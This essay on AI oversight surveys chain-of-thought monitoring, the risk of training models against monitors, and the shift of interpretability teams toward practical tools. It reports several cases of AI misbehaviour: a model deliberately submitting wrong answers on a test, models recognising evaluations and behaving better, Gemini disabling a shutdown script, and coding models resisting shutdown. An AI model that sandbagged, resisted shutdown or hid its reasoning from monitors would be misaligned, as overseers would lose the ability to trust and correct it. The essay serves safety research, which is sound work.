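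A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't create this incentive, but staff can still act on what it finds, and that can select for misaligned models that write nothing suspicious. Suppose 20% of training runs would produce an openly misaligned model, 1% a misaligned model that writes nothing suspicious, and 79% a sound one. If the developer starts again whenever the monitor finds a problem, the chance of ending up with a misaligned model that the monitor misses rises from 1% to 1.25%, but the total chance of a misaligned model falls from 21% to 1.25%, so restarting is much safer overall. Bowman accepted this selection effect in his plan for bumpers, and it is small when the developer restarts a few times.

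It could be much larger if a company discarded individual training episodes that a monitor flagged. The model would then learn only from episodes that passed, and the company would be making that selection many thousands of times. I would count that as training against the monitor, even though the reward contains no penalty.

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement that called the monitoring of written reasoning a "fragile opportunity". They warned that developers could lose it by rewarding reasoning for its appearance, or even without training on the reasoning directly. Heavy training on results alone might let a model's language drift away from ordinary English, and new designs might let models reason in numbers instead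 of words. The researchers asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it.

The practice that followed is to read the reasoning but keep it out of the reward. When OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it said it had not directly supervised their reasoning. With this practice, the company gives up an easy way to reduce some cheating. It also has to hide or summarise the unpolished reasoning, which may contain things it can't show customers.

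Companies also break the rule by accident, as Anthropic did when it exposed the private reasoning of Mythos Preview and two earlier models to its reward code. This probably put much less pressure on the models than OpenAI's experiment did, because reward code can receive the reasoning without rewarding it for looking good. Still, the fault persisted across three models at a company that was trying to avoid it. A written policy is evidently not enough, and someone has to check what the reward code receives.

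Outsiders are beginning to check whether training has made models harder to oversee. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI covers four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo will see records of training interventions as well as the finished models.

### Use or growing capability

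Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic saw Claude Mythos 5.2 solve more problems without writing its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same trend across frontier models in December 2026. Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked, and the institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring written reasoning.

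If monitoring a model's written reasoning makes that reasoning less informative, a company might reserve monitoring for the most dangerous cases. But switching the monitor off would not keep the reasoning informative if the decline happens because more capable models need to write less.

The best evidence so far suggests that growing capability, rather than the use of monitors, reduces models' need to write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so a monitor's verdicts cannot yet have affected the model's rewards. The finding also fits the explanation that models write out their reasoning when a problem is too long to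 solve otherwise. A stronger model does more per token, so fewer problems require it to write.

This doesn't rule out that using monitoring makes it somewhat less effective. Training on rewards could still affect how often models reason silently, which is separate from whether they can. Monitoring could also affect pretraining indirectly, since new models learn from text that includes public discussions of how companies monitor models. Nobody seems to have measured how much that matters.

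Training on results can also change a model's reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models such as o3 often used words like "marinade" and "overshadow" in their reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. In one case a model worked out all ten correct answers to a test, then submitted only five of them and deliberately changed two to wrong ones. A monitor would have found plenty to flag in that reasoning, but the odd vocabulary suggests that reasoning may not stay readable even if nobody penalises it.

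So the case for restraint is strong, but it applies only to using the monitor's verdicts as a reward and to designs that would move a model's reasoning out of text altogether. It gives a company no reason to leave the monitor off. If anything, companies should make heavy use now of a tool that is going to lose its value anyway, while its readings can still help researchers check its replacement.

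The tools most likely to replace current ones monitor a model's internal activity, and the rule against rewarding a model for passing a monitor would have to cover them too. A model trained until an internal monitor stops flagging it might change its internal activity without changing its aims. Companies that already run probes in production should probably decide now which internal monitors they will never use as a reward.

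### Google DeepMind gives up on complete explanations

Dario Amodei hoped for something much better than a probe when he wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI and wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He thought extremely powerful models might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so researchers were racing to understand them in time, and he urged other companies to put more people on the work.

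Interpretability research was already in some trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how tens of millions of dollars followed a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers learned to find concepts in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same model. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

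Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding such combinations. In December 2025 the team explained why it had changed course. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity from a few components, but concluded that nobody knew what a given amount of error meant, or whether reducing it by 10% brought them closer to understanding the model. The team learned more by testing the tools on practical tasks. For example, it had expected detectors built on autoencoders to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

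The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a "proxy task", a concrete test of progress on it, such as finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model. It tries the simplest methods first. If an exploratory project shows no promise after about two weeks, the researchers are supposed to stop, or at least consciously decide to continue.

Nanda and colleagues' favourite example is from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent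 years developing, did no better. Nanda and colleagues concede that the subtraction itself might have pushed the model toward bad behaviour, though they doubt it.

They went even further toward simplicity with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. They added a sentence saying that shutdown took priority, and Gemini always complied. They never needed to look inside the model. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with such an instruction.)

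This is a good argument for trying methods that take little effort first, but the Gemini case worked because the model's reasoning was readable. If written reasoning becomes less informative, more problems will require the methods that take more effort. The argument for pragmatism therefore depends partly on being able to learn from a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less useful as a tool.

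Nanda and colleagues asked themselves whether they were giving up, and answered "Maybe?" They had given up on fully reverse-engineering models, which they thought was unnecessary for making advanced AI go well. They still want some researchers to pursue complete explanation, as one of several approaches that might work, though they disagree among themselves about how many people should work on basic science. They think the next researcher to join the field will usually do more good on a practical problem.

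Richard Ngo, who had earlier defended interpretability against Segerie, objected in the comments on the announcement that this way of choosing projects steers people away from the most important discoveries. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. He also complained that much of the field seemed to have given up on solving the problem. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps, and that some people really believe such steps can greatly reduce the risk.

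I find Ngo's argument more convincing when applied to the whole field than to one company's safety team. Someone has to try for the breakthrough, but it doesn't have to be the few people who can test monitors on unreleased models.

### Anthropic turns to work that pays off sooner

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team announced that it too had moved away from seeking a full account of how models work. Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on some basic science of how models think and generalise. A full account had proved difficult, while translating models' internal activity into text was going better.

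The text comes from tools like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, in which one model describes another's activity in words. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer and gave ethical reasons, without writing that it might be in a test, but the tool's description of its activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that the tool found signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned a test in most of them.

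The tool also did well on a proxy task: AI agents that used it were better than other agents at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data, which answers a doubt Nanda and colleagues had raised about an earlier exercise of this kind, where investigators could solve part of the problem by searching the data for suspicious documents.

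Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One likely reason is that their training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. An auditor can treat a suspicious phrase as a lead and confirm it by other means, but a monitor that had to clear or stop millions of exchanges based on such phrases would not have time to do so.

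Partial tools did pull these people away from a fuller solution to some extent. Lindsey says the team has recently spent a lot of time investigating incidents, including attacks by Claude on real systems, because the company increasingly needs to explain what its models were "thinking". Those hours could have gone into basic research, but the incidents would have needed explaining whatever tools Anthropic had adopted. Disappointing progress was also a major reason for the change at both companies. Google DeepMind's team regrets putting so much work into autoencoders before checking whether they were useful, and there the ambitious programme had drawn effort away from practical tools.

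The turn could still be a mistake if the ambitious programme was about to succeed.

### Whether networks are easier to understand than believed

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying single neurons because they misread evidence he had helped produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, who later led interpretability at Anthropic, studied an image model called InceptionV1, in which one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The accepted explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same one. If so, the mix of concepts in a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers must separate the concepts before they can study the network, which is what sparse autoencoders were meant to do.

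When Cammarata looked again, he saw that the neuron detects a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. He now thinks most such mixtures arise because neurons come to detect related things as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was random.

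Cammarata also ran an experiment on InceptionV1, whose early investigators could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general where a larger model had neurons for particular kinds, whereas superposition predicts that they should be the most tangled.

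Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. In the Qwen3-32B audit, roughly 90% of units had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. (He counts each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units.) In 2023 he had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but Mowshowitz warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. A fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

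Nanda thinks Cammarata counts too generously. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the share depends on the threshold, especially on how many of a neuron's weak responses are included. His employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February, so it gains if people believe him.

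Other researchers doubt that readable neurons would solve the problem, even if he is right about them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is very different from knowing what they do together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, combined with one for socks, might be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs, and a modern model has far more.

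Errors also compound. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and a researcher has a 90% chance of understanding each one correctly, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 12%, assuming the mistakes are independent. Cammarata would reply that they are not independent. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every word you fill in limits what its neighbours can be, so a wrong answer soon conflicts with others. I think the disagreement depends mainly on whether he is right about this. If he is, understanding a whole network could be easier than reliably understanding one part of it, and searching directly for something like "deception" is the harder way to begin.

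By mid-November Goodfire had published more evidence, which *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises. Removing the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and automatically written explanations could predict when neurons would respond. These results support studying the strong responses first, but they are less reassuring about safety, because a small average change can hide a large one in rare situations. As testingthewaters recalls, researchers took up this work partly to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had expected, and explanations that hold on ordinary text might fail in those cases. Nanda's team had expected something similar in 2025, when it described networks as having some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules that also matter.

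### What each side would do next

Nanda's team plans to spend the next year on problems that current models already have. It would keep working on ways to stop models from behaving differently in tests, keep looking for signs of deception in real transcripts, and develop a new method only after prompts, probes and simple steering had failed. Anthropic's team has similar plans but puts more emphasis on catching misalignment that a model never writes down and on tracing bad behaviour to its cause in training. Anthropic's team also reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, which gives it some reason to hurry.

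Cammarata would put much more effort into the networks themselves. He wants AI agents to label neurons, trace their connections and run experiments on a very large scale, so that each part of the map can be used to correct the rest. His most ambitious claim is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative. If he is right, the reward would be enormous. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a nearly perfect brain scan running on every deployed model, and developers weakening the parts that produce deception, but it cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about the result or what it means.

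These plans compete for staff less than they would have a few years ago, because agents can now do much of the labelling. They still compete for computing power and for access to the strongest models, whose designs are secret. I'd give most of a company's interpretability budget to monitors for unwritten reasoning, because companies are losing the tool they now depend on, and a smaller but definite share to Cammarata's long-term programme. Independent laboratories could give that programme a larger share, since they can work on large open models such as Kimi K3, for which Cammarata reports results similar to those for Qwen.

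The two sides could also agree on a test. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious methods should be judged by what they achieve on real tasks. Goodfire could give its map of a model to investigators who don't know what fault someone has planted in the model, while other investigators look for the same fault with text-producing tools and simple probes. If the investigators with the map found faults that the others missed, particularly faults that appear only in unusual situations, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have a strong reason to move researchers back to ambitious methods.
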